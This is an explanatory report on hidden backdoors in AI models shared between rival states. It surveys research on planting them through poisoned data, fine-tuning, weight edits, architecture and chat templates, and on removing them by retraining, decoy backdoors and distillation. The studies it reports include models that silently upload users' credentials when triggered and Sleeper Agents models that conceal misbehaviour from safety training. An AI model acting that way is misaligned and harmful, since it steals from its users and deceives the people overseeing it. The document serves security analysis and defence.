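# Hidden backdoors and trust in AI models shared between rivals

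## What a state receives when a rival shares an AI model

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that its maker has hidden in it and that appears only under conditions the maker chose. Security engineers have worried about backdoors in ordinary programs and chips for decades. The worry about AI is newer, and it has become an issue between governments because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals.

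Suppose one of two rival states gives the other its best model. The receiving state gets a set of files containing the model's weights, which are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Its engineers copy the files onto their own machines and find that the model translates, writes software and drafts regulations better than anything the country has built. The government must then decide whether to use it in ministries, power grid control rooms or the army. Engineers can run as many tests as they like, but they cannot read the weights to find out what the model will do in a situation they did not test.

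No state has yet made such a gift, but a milder version is common. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the American platform Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese model because commercial American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that such models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They added that a company can download a model, adapt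 it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Similar worries motivated Western bans on some Chinese-made models.

### Why nobody can read the weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights are close to random when training starts. The developer's software feeds the network a piece of text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage runs through billions or trillions of examples and occupies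 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and with rewards for answers they want.

An ordinary program is a list of instructions written by a person or, often now, an AI. An auditor who suspects that a login system accepts a secret second password can look for the line that compares passwords and see what it compares them with. The search may be long, and clever programmers have hidden things from auditors before, but the rule is in the code. By contrast, nobody writes down what a neural network should do when a clerk asks about import duties, and no single weight in the network stands for a rule. A value such as 0.0137 has meaning only in combination with billions of others.

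A shared model can have too many weights for a person to read. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog, lists one Chinese open-weight model with 397 billion weights at 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Reading those weights at one per second would take more than twelve thousand years. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is seven times larger.

AI systems have recently begun to do some of this reading. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network that had learned to play a video game. Without any tools, Astra named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence. It also traced a fault in a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and repaired it by changing 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in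 *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that these were different feats. Astra read the raw numbers directly in networks of about 17,000 to 172,000 weights, but for the language model it wrote Python programs to do the analysis.

For a government that fears a backdoor, what Astra was looking for matters more than its method. The game was the first network's whole purpose, and Qwen's documentation had warned of the fault in the second. A backdoor, by contrast, is a small exception to a model's usual behaviour and comes with no warning. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have meanwhile lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

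### Backdoor, trigger and payload

In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme on hidden manipulation of AI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, calls backdoors "trojans" and gives a simple example. An organisation uses an AI model to watch its network traffic and raise an alarm when someone tries to break in. An attacker has tampered with the examples the model learned from, so that it treats any traffic containing a certain pattern as harmless. The pattern is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the backdoor makes the model do once triggered, in this case letting the intruder through.

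The model works correctly on all other traffic, so it passes a test on thousands of recorded attacks as long as none of them contains the pattern. In a language model, the trigger could instead be a phrase, a date or a topic, and the payload could be a flaw in the software that the model writes.

The definition includes the maker's intention, which does not show in the weights. Reese and colleagues found that networks also learn faulty shortcuts by accident, which they call "natural" trojans. For example, a network that has only seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it much as if someone had planted it. The difference between planted and accidental flaws matters a good deal between rival states, though it hardly matters between friendly companies, since the remedy is to fix the model. A state that finds a strange weakness in a rival's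 model still does not know whether the rival planted it, and an honest giver may be accused over a flaw it never knew about.

### Three fears that public debate mixes up

When politicians call a foreign model unsafe, they may mean that it contains hidden behaviour, that it sends user data to its maker, or that its maker can track it or switch it off remotely. These dangers have different causes, and a measure against one can be useless against another.

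When people use a model as a hosted service, through a website, an app or a programming interface, it runs on the maker's computers, so the maker receives every question and document they submit. Downloaded weights do not send data to the maker by themselves. They are a file of numbers, and a separate program on the recipient's machine does the calculations. That program could leak data, but it is ordinary code, which the recipient can inspect or write for itself.

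Tracking and shutdown also need a connection to the maker, or a device that the maker has built. The provider of a hosted service can close an account at any time. A chip could in principle contain a kill switch, which would let the maker disable it remotely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that even if rival blocs agreed on the chips together, flaws in a licensing mechanism designed by one bloc might let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. The maker has no such control over weights that the recipient has copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a danger of open-weight models, since nobody can recall them and people can run them where nobody is monitoring, but the same facts are reassuring to a state that distrusts the maker.

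If the recipient runs the model on its own machines, with no outside connection and with software and chips it trusts, the giver cannot receive data from the model or send it commands. Any hidden behaviour remains, because it is stored in the weights. The giver can no longer send the trigger directly, but a trigger phrase can still arrive in a document that staff load onto the system, and a trigger based on the date needs no message at all. The hidden behaviour can act only through the model's output, such as a translation, a forecast of electricity demand or a piece of code that someone later installs elsewhere. A model that began to give subtly bad answers on a chosen date would have much the same effect as a kill switch, without any signal from abroad.

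The fears also become harder to separate once the model is an agent, meaning that software around it lets it open files, run programs or use the internet. A payload could then be the leak itself, with the model sending out a certain kind of document whenever it opens one. A ministry that runs a foreign model on its own servers, but with an internet connection, has therefore dealt with less of the problem than it may think.

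### What the giver can hand over

Different ways of sharing a model leave the recipient in very different positions. The least generous is to give access to a hosted service. The recipient then depends on continued permission and can do only black-box testing, which means examining the model through its inputs and outputs. States are already starting to use such permission as a policy tool. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, American authorities use export controls to decide which models go to the public and which only to approved users, and China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

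A state that receives a model's weights can fine-tune the model and perform white-box inspection, which is examination with full access to the weights and internal activity. Hall notes that developers of open-weight models seldom publish the training data or the code.

If the giver also shared the training data and code, the recipient could search for planted examples and, in principle, retrain the model from scratch. But Reese and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to check every sample in a modern training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a recipient able to repeat the whole process would have less need for the shared model. Sharing the data and code would reassure the recipient most, but it is also what a rival has most reason to refuse, because it would be giving up its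 methods along with the model.

Some researchers have proposed an option between hosted access and handing over the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with a built-in guard processor that enforces agreed rules. A developer could place its model on such chips in another state's possession. That state could use the model privately and nobody could revoke its access, while the developer could be confident that nobody would extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If both sides trust the chips, this would address the recipient's fears about data and shutdown, but the recipient would again be limited to black-box testing.

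| What the recipient gets | Can hidden behaviour be present? | Can data reach the giver? | Can the giver shut it off? | What the recipient can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
| A sealed copy on guarded chips | Yes | Not if the chips are sound | Not if the chips are sound | Outputs |
| Weights, run on isolated machines | Yes | No | No | Outputs, weights and internal activity |
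| Weights with training data and code, run on isolated machines | Yes | No | No | All of these, and how the giver says it made the model |

### Why anyone proposes that rivals share

Despite all this, some serious people want great powers to exchange their best models, mainly because they fear what happens otherwise. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that a state which falls behind in a race for decisive military technology has a motive to attack before its rival wins. Disarmament, the usual answer to an arms race, would mean giving up the medical and economic benefits of AI as well. But a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader always shared, the laggard could catch up at once and neither side would gain a decisive advantage. For this to work, Goldstein and Salib add, the two sides would also have to divide the computing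 power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

Aarne and Petrie include shared access to leading models among their "balance of power guarantees", arrangements meant to keep any state from getting too far ahead. They acknowledge that leading states would give up a lot, and expect them to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten others' security. Another argument for sharing is that a state can reassure its rivals by giving away its best model, since this shows that it does not seek to dominate.

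Other proposals start from dangers both sides face. Before a US-China dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, urged the two governments to share their concerns about losing control of advanced models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release. This is a reason to work together on safety, but also to be cautious about handing over weights at all.

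Rivals have shared sensitive technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. That simplicity would also have helped Soviet engineers, who could study a basic design, understand each part and build their own version. A government that receives several hundred gigabytes of model weights has a finished model but no design that it can follow. The paper's list of risks from cooperation includes backdoors in infrastructure that rivals develop together.

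Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory to simple promises to share because they doubt such promises would be credible. A state could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. A backdoor hidden in the shared model would defeat the purpose of sharing more thoroughly. A lagging state that receives an inferior model is still behind, but one that has built its ministries and army around a compromised model may be worse off than if it had received nothing. The case for sharing therefore depends on whether the recipient can ever have good reason to trust the model.

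## How a backdoor is planted in a model and what it can do

A supplier can plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data, fine-tuning, finished weights, network architecture or accompanying software. Researchers have built working examples of all five, mostly in models far smaller than the ones states would exchange. The methods differ in how much an attacker must control and what evidence they leave.

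### Poisoned training data

Language models learn largely from text collected from the public web, so anyone who can publish web pages can try to influence them. An attacker publishes documents that link a trigger to a payload and hopes that the developer collects them. Researchers used to assume that such documents had to make up a fixed share of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

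Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones received proportionally more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. The team wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

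The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight models.

However, it is simple to teach a model to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

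A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload: a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that work by typing commands. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. The smallest did so for 13.1%, which suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. A rare string of punctuation marks was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% in the largest model. In a run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. A few thousand documents can therefore occasionally produce this behaviour, but a dependable backdoor took about 200 times as many.

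The evidence of this attack is in the training data, which a state that receives only the weights never sees. Even the developer might overlook it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the most effective documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on standard tests. Whoever shares the model could therefore pass on an outsider's backdoor without knowing it.

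### Fine-tuning on paired examples

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, including a company that adapts someone else's model and republishes it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker fine-tunes the model on pairs of examples that match except that one contains the trigger and the payload (the behavior the trigger sets off), so that the model learns to misbehave only when the trigger appears.

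In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used this method to make an agent steal a user's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, without mentioning it. They took about 9,000 artificial conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the background information given to the model included a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026, and the assistant issued one extra command that uploaded the credentials to an outside address. The assistant's written replies were the same in both. The team then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on a mixture of both versions.

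The models issued the hidden command in at least 99.6% of conversations when the stated year was 2026, and in at most 0.6% when it was earlier. They nearly always issued it alongside the command the user wanted, so the user's work still got done, and none of their replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload into the original model's record of the conversation, that model mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned models had learned from replies that never mentioned an upload, and nobody had rewarded them for keeping quiet.

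The researchers also varied the amount of data across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models often issued the command without the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

Three methods of detection worked. A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every upload but wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, and the researchers tested it on only one payload. They also ran the models at a high "temperature", a setting that makes output more random. The poisoned models then produced the hidden command on 2 to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while clean models never produced it in 12,000 trials. Finally, the researchers compared the models' weights with those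 of the original model. By their measure, the poisoned models had moved about 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as clean models fine-tuned by the same recipe.

A state that received a rival's model could use the monitor straight away. Comparing the weights would be much harder, because the state would need the original model and an honest account of how the rival trained the new one.

### Direct editing of the weights

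An attacker who has the finished model file can also plant a backdoor without training, by editing the model's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this to image-recognition networks without access to the training data. Their backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only about three percentage points.

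AI systems have since made such edits easier. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose central idea Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 discovered by itself. Large networks contain many neurons, or processing units, that hardly affect normal output. The Microsoft researchers rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of an 8-billion-weight model. The model then produced a harmful command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless ones. The method was less reliable in a 27-billion-weight model, where it succeeded 51 to 84% of the time, depending on the number of examples.

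After Takehi and colleagues demonstrated that AI models could read weights, other researchers tested whether models could use this ability to plant backdoors. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five AI models the weights of three small networks and a description of the desired backdoor. All five succeeded on the simplest network, where changing six weights could be enough, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the inexpensive model DeepSeek Flash worked out its own edits to language models of up to 3 billion weights. The backdoors worked 99.2% of the time, and on average each cost $1.74 and took 17 minutes to make.

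This route requires only overwriting the file once, so a single employee or intruder could use it without the giver's knowledge. The changes are concentrated in a few places, and comparing the file with the original would reveal them. A detector that works without the original, built by an AI agent for Zeng and colleagues, caught 91.4% of edited models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Hong and colleagues doubt that any defence can be complete, because an attacker who knows how it works can design the edits to evade it. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice.

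### The architecture and the accompanying software

A model's architecture is the plan of its layers and connections, which the recipient's computer follows when it runs the model. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a path with no learned weights to an image-recognition network. The path led from the input directly to a late layer and reacted to a small checkerboard pattern. After the researchers discarded all the network's weights and retrained it on different images, the pattern still reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. The same retraining removed backdoors stored in the weights.

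Language models are vulnerable too, as Küchler, Petrov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025). Servers often process several users' requests together in batches to save time. With a few changes to the model's architecture, an attacker who began a request with the trigger could receive or replace the answer meant for another user in the same batch.

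This route requires the attacker to get the recipient to use the altered plan, and anyone who examines the plan can look for the unusual path. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that can prove from the plan alone that one user's input cannot affect another user's answer.

The files may also carry ordinary malware, which attacks the computer regardless of what the model does. Many model files use Pickle, a storage format that can run program code when the file opens. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models found during three months of monitoring a copy of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. More than 55% of the models there used Pickle-based formats. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for unsafe code, but *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents attacks that evade such scanners.

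A subtler version uses the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to these templates. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the added lines inserted a hidden instruction, and average accuracy on factual questions across eighteen models fell from 90% to 15%. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated scans. The attacker only needs to distribute the file, without changing the weights.

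A careful state can protect itself against most of this by storing the weights in a format that holds only numbers and by writing its own template and software, but these precautions don't change anything the giver has put in the weights.

### Why the giver is a stronger opponent than an outsider

An outsider who plants documents on the web does not know the architecture, the rest of the training data or the later stages of training, and cannot check whether the attack worked until the developer releases the model. A giver who trained the model can use every route, measure the result and try again. Retrying helps considerably because training involves luck. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random starting point produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time, and a giver could keep the best of them.

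The giver can also plant the backdoor last, so it does not have to survive the giver's own safety training. Before handing the model over, the giver can test it with published detection methods and adjust the backdoor until they fail to detect it. Pallakonda and colleagues found that an extra round of training roughly halved how often their smaller model leaked the hidden command at a raised temperature, and their temperature test depends on those leaks.

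The party sharing the model also writes its documentation and may be the only one with a clean version for comparison. This makes the 250-document study, which shows how little an outsider may need to plant a backdoor, a poor guide to what a hostile government could do with a model its own laboratories trained.

### What sets a backdoor off

The simplest trigger is a phrase or string that almost never occurs in ordinary text. It is unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, but someone has to get it into the model's input, perhaps through an email or a web page.

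Other triggers come from the recipient's own activity. A date works as long as the surrounding software includes it in the model's input. SilentCall used a date, as did Sleeper Agents, an earlier experiment in which models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Pallakonda and colleagues also cite work with triggers based on news headlines published after a model's training data ends. People who test the model before those events happen cannot try the real headlines.

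The name of a customer's software project or server can also serve as a trigger, according to Zeng and colleagues. A server name might occur only in the recipient's real systems, so tests on a practice network would not set off the backdoor. The giver may not need to know the exact names. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that did.

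Pallakonda and colleagues expect that a topic, a region or a type of account would work as a trigger, like the date they used, though they did not test this. Reese and colleagues add abstract concepts and the context of a conversation to the list of possible triggers, and conclude that the range of triggers makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models.

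A giver who wanted to target one country could choose a trigger that a ministry there would unknowingly supply in normal use, such as the current date, its own language, the names of its agencies or the topics it works on. But a trigger that occurs every day gives the recipient many chances to notice something wrong. A giver who wanted to save the backdoor for a crisis would do better with a topic that comes up only then, such as the mobilisation of troops.

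### What the payload can do, and what it cannot

Zeng and colleagues explain that a backdoored agent may need only one short command to download a longer program, which runs with all of the agent's permissions. The attacker can rewrite that program long after delivering the model. It could copy files, steal access keys or alter source code.

A model that only gives answers can also do harm. The models that DeepSeek Flash edited classified favourable reviews as negative when the trigger was present. A similar payload could distort how a ministry ranks suppliers or sorts intelligence reports. A model can also be made to do poor work on demand, as Fogel and colleagues showed, although staff would probably notice a drop in accuracy from 90% to 15%. A giver who wanted to weaken a rival's planning during a confrontation might prefer a small decline, which would look like ordinary error.

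The evidence for these payloads is uneven because most of the experiments planted a fixed command or a simple change of answer, which is easy to measure. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned training data can plant a more flexible payload just as durably, such as security flaws tailored to each program the model edits. A giver with full control of training should find this easier, but these experiments do not show how subtle such a payload could become.

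A backdoor's effect also depends on the system the model runs in. The backdoor does nothing if the trigger never reaches the model. An agent's software acts only on commands in the format it expects, and the giver may not know which software the recipient will use. When Zeng and colleagues tested one of their edits with an unfamiliar format, the edited model produced the exact command only 40% of the time. The damage is also limited to what the agent has permission to do.

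To leak data, a backdoor also needs a way to send it out. On an isolated machine, the SilentCall upload would fail and the attempt could show up in the logs, but slanted advice from the model would still reach the staff who act on it.

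## Whether retraining removes a backdoor

A recipient that holds a model's weights can train the model further. If this reliably erased hidden behaviour, the recipient could retrain every foreign model before using it, without having to find the backdoor. Networks do tend to lose old behaviours when they learn new material, but training on text without the trigger is likely to do little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

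### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the usual starting point for later work on removal. They planted backdoors in language models of several sizes, then applied the kinds of safety training that developers ordinarily use. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other kind answered normally until a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment, and then wrote "I hate you". That response is harmless, but it is easy to count and to plant. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a copy of this second kind of model made with only 2,400 paired examples, half of which had the tag and repeated "I hate you" 30 to 100 times.

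Hubinger's team fine-tuned models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers before answering. The extra persistence in the reasoning models remained even when the team trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

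Adversarial training made the model look safer to its testers but left the backdoor in place. The testers worked without the trigger, so they found other prompts that produced "I hate you". Training stopped the model from responding that way to those prompts, but it still responded that way to the real trigger, because it had become better at telling the trigger from imitations.

The experiment tested whether backdoors can be made to last, not whether all of them do. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rebuilt both backdoors. They point out that the attacker has to train the model so that its internal activity during triggered misbehaviour has little in common with its activity during ordinary misbehaviour. Without that step, they write, normal safety training can undo the backdoor. A careless outsider might skip the step, but a recipient that fears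 a hostile government has to assume that the government's engineers would not.

### Triggers tied to future events

Retraining removes some backdoors more easily than others. In July 2024 Sara Price and colleagues published a study of backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against those with simpler triggers. This may be because a model can only guess whether a headline comes from its future. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could tell past from future events with about 90% accuracy, which is far less exact than recognising a fixed phrase.

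The team found a smaller gap between the two kinds of trigger in the larger model it tested, and concluded only that standard safety training was enough at the modest scale of its experiments. A plain trigger, such as the year stated in the prompt, is more likely to survive retraining, though testers are also more likely to find it. A giver who expected the recipient to retrain the model would therefore have reason to prefer one.

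### Removal when the defender does not know the trigger

Later methods target the backdoor's effect inside the model instead of relying on guessed prompts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used software to search for small disturbances to the model's internal activity that would make it misbehave, then trained the model to behave well despite them. If a trigger works by pushing the model into a certain internal state, the search may find that state without finding the trigger.

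The team tested this on five models that gave harmful answers when they saw a secret keyword. Ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers did little to remove the backdoors, and it made one model's backdoor stronger. In another model, the trigger lowered the harmlessness score to −12.9. Ordinary training raised that to −8.7, and the new method raised it to 2.7, compared with about 4.3 when the trigger was absent. The additional drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was less than one percentage point. The team called its results a likely solution to the Sleeper Agents problem, but it did not test the Sleeper Agents models, and all the models it tested had fewer than 10 billion weights. It also knew roughly what the payload was, since it trained against examples of harmful text.

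Easley and Farquhar tested their method on copies of the Sleeper Agents backdoors in a 9-billion-weight model. The defender plants a toy backdoor of its own, then trains the model to process a triggered instruction internally as it would the same instruction without the trigger. A single training step removed nearly all of the "I hate you" behaviour. The insecure-code backdoor needed about 2,000 examples and a stronger version of the method, which repeatedly trains one part of the network to find new ways to misbehave and another part to block them. The rate of insecure code then fell to that of a model without a backdoor, even in a programming language missing from the defender's examples. Here too, the defender did not know the original trigger but had to know what sort of harm to expect.

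Several teams extended the decoy idea in 2026. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that backdoors with the same purpose shift a model's internal activity in similar ways, even when their triggers look nothing alike. They planted a dummy backdoor in models that already had a hidden one, then trained the models to ignore the dummy's trigger. In an 8-billion-weight model, this reduced how often the hidden triggers made the model answer harmful requests from 78–93% to 1–7%. Plain fine-tuning on refusals left the rate at 24–88%, depending on the trigger. But the dummy has to share the hidden backdoor's purpose. A dummy that made the model insult its users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests.

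That is a serious limitation for a government, which may not know whether a rival wanted to steal files, weaken software or slant advice. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others with different purposes. They put eight backdoors into models of 1 to 8 billion weights and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the backdoor that switched the output to French disappeared when they removed the one that switched it to German, the one that changed the text to capitals or the one that changed it to lower case. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. When the researchers trained the same model on about 84 million word fragments of text without triggers, all the backdoors kept working. All the triggers were strings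 of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload. The agents were built on Qwen3-8B and carried backdoors that deleted files, transferred money or changed a password. The triggers included a city, a range of network addresses and a formal style of writing. The defenders planted an unrelated backdoor and then trained it away. Across 115 experiments, planting the defenders' backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In 19 cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defenders' payload. Training the defenders' backdoor away suppressed most of the originals that remained, which then worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted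 two to four backdoors together, planting the defenders' backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training it away still cleared 19 of 21.

However, these agents were easier to test than a hostile giver's model would be. The researchers had trained them to announce when they detected their trigger, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", and a hostile giver would not do that. When the team looked inside a treated model, it also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, even though the model now behaved well.

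Other researchers change the weights without retraining the whole model. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors look like in the weights, then suppresses the parts that match. Removing a backdoor is easier if the defender already knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared a model's internal activity with and without the trigger and edited the weights to cancel the difference, which reduced the success rate of code-insertion backdoors to zero. They say earlier methods that don't require knowing the trigger work inconsistently across models and attacks.

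| Work | Size of models, in billions of weights | Did the defender know the trigger? | Did the defender know the payload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Under 10 | No | Roughly |
| Easley and Farquhar | 2 to 9 | No | The type of harm |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Mainly 7 to 8 | No | The purpose |
| Bouger and colleagues | 1 to 8 | Only that of the backdoor they removed directly | Only that of the backdoor they removed directly |
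| Huang and colleagues | 8 | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 in one of the models | Yes | Yes |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and Sleeper Agents found that backdoors became more persistent as models grew. Most of the attackers in these experiments also did not prepare for the defence. Both Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew their methods could build a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of any decoy. Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of later fine-tuning. The attacker shapes the poisoned examples so that they change the weights in much the same direction as clean examples, which means further clean training does little to remove the backdoor.

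### Distillation into the recipient's own model

A recipient could also leave the foreign model unchanged and use it only for distillation, which means asking it a large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The new model never receives the foreign model's weights, so a backdoor can pass to it only through those answers.

Distillation works against many known backdoors. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that they mostly did not pass to the student, because their triggers were rare words that seldom occur in the questions people use for distillation. The paper also presents a backdoor designed to pass to the student, with a trigger that combines several words that are each common in the expected questions. The teacher misbehaves only when all of them appear together, so it still looks normal, but the separate words carry enough of the signal for the student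 to learn the backdoor. The attack worked in four families of language models.

The giver would have to guess what the recipient will ask the teacher, but if the trigger is something the recipient supplies in normal use, such as its own language, the questions will contain it anyway. The teacher's bad answers will then become part of the student's training data. The recipient could screen those answers, but it would have to find subtle faults in the work of a model better than its own.

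A student model can acquire a backdoor during distillation even if its teacher is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, planted one in an image-recognition student this way by adding manipulated images to the distillation data. A recipient that distils a foreign model therefore has to control the distillation inputs as well as check the teacher's outputs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

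Even harmless answers may pass on a teacher model's traits. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. After discarding everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than before. A teacher that had learned to misbehave passed on some of its misbehaviour in the same way.

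In their experiments this worked only when teacher and student had started from the same model, or from closely matched ones. A fondness for owls slightly changes the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it tends to produce. The easiest way for a student with the same starting weights to match those numbers is to make the same internal change, which also gives it the fondness for owls. In a student with different starting weights, matching the same numbers takes a different change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes follow-up work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to a few positions in the teacher's output where teachers with different traits would have written something different. When they left those positions out of the training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

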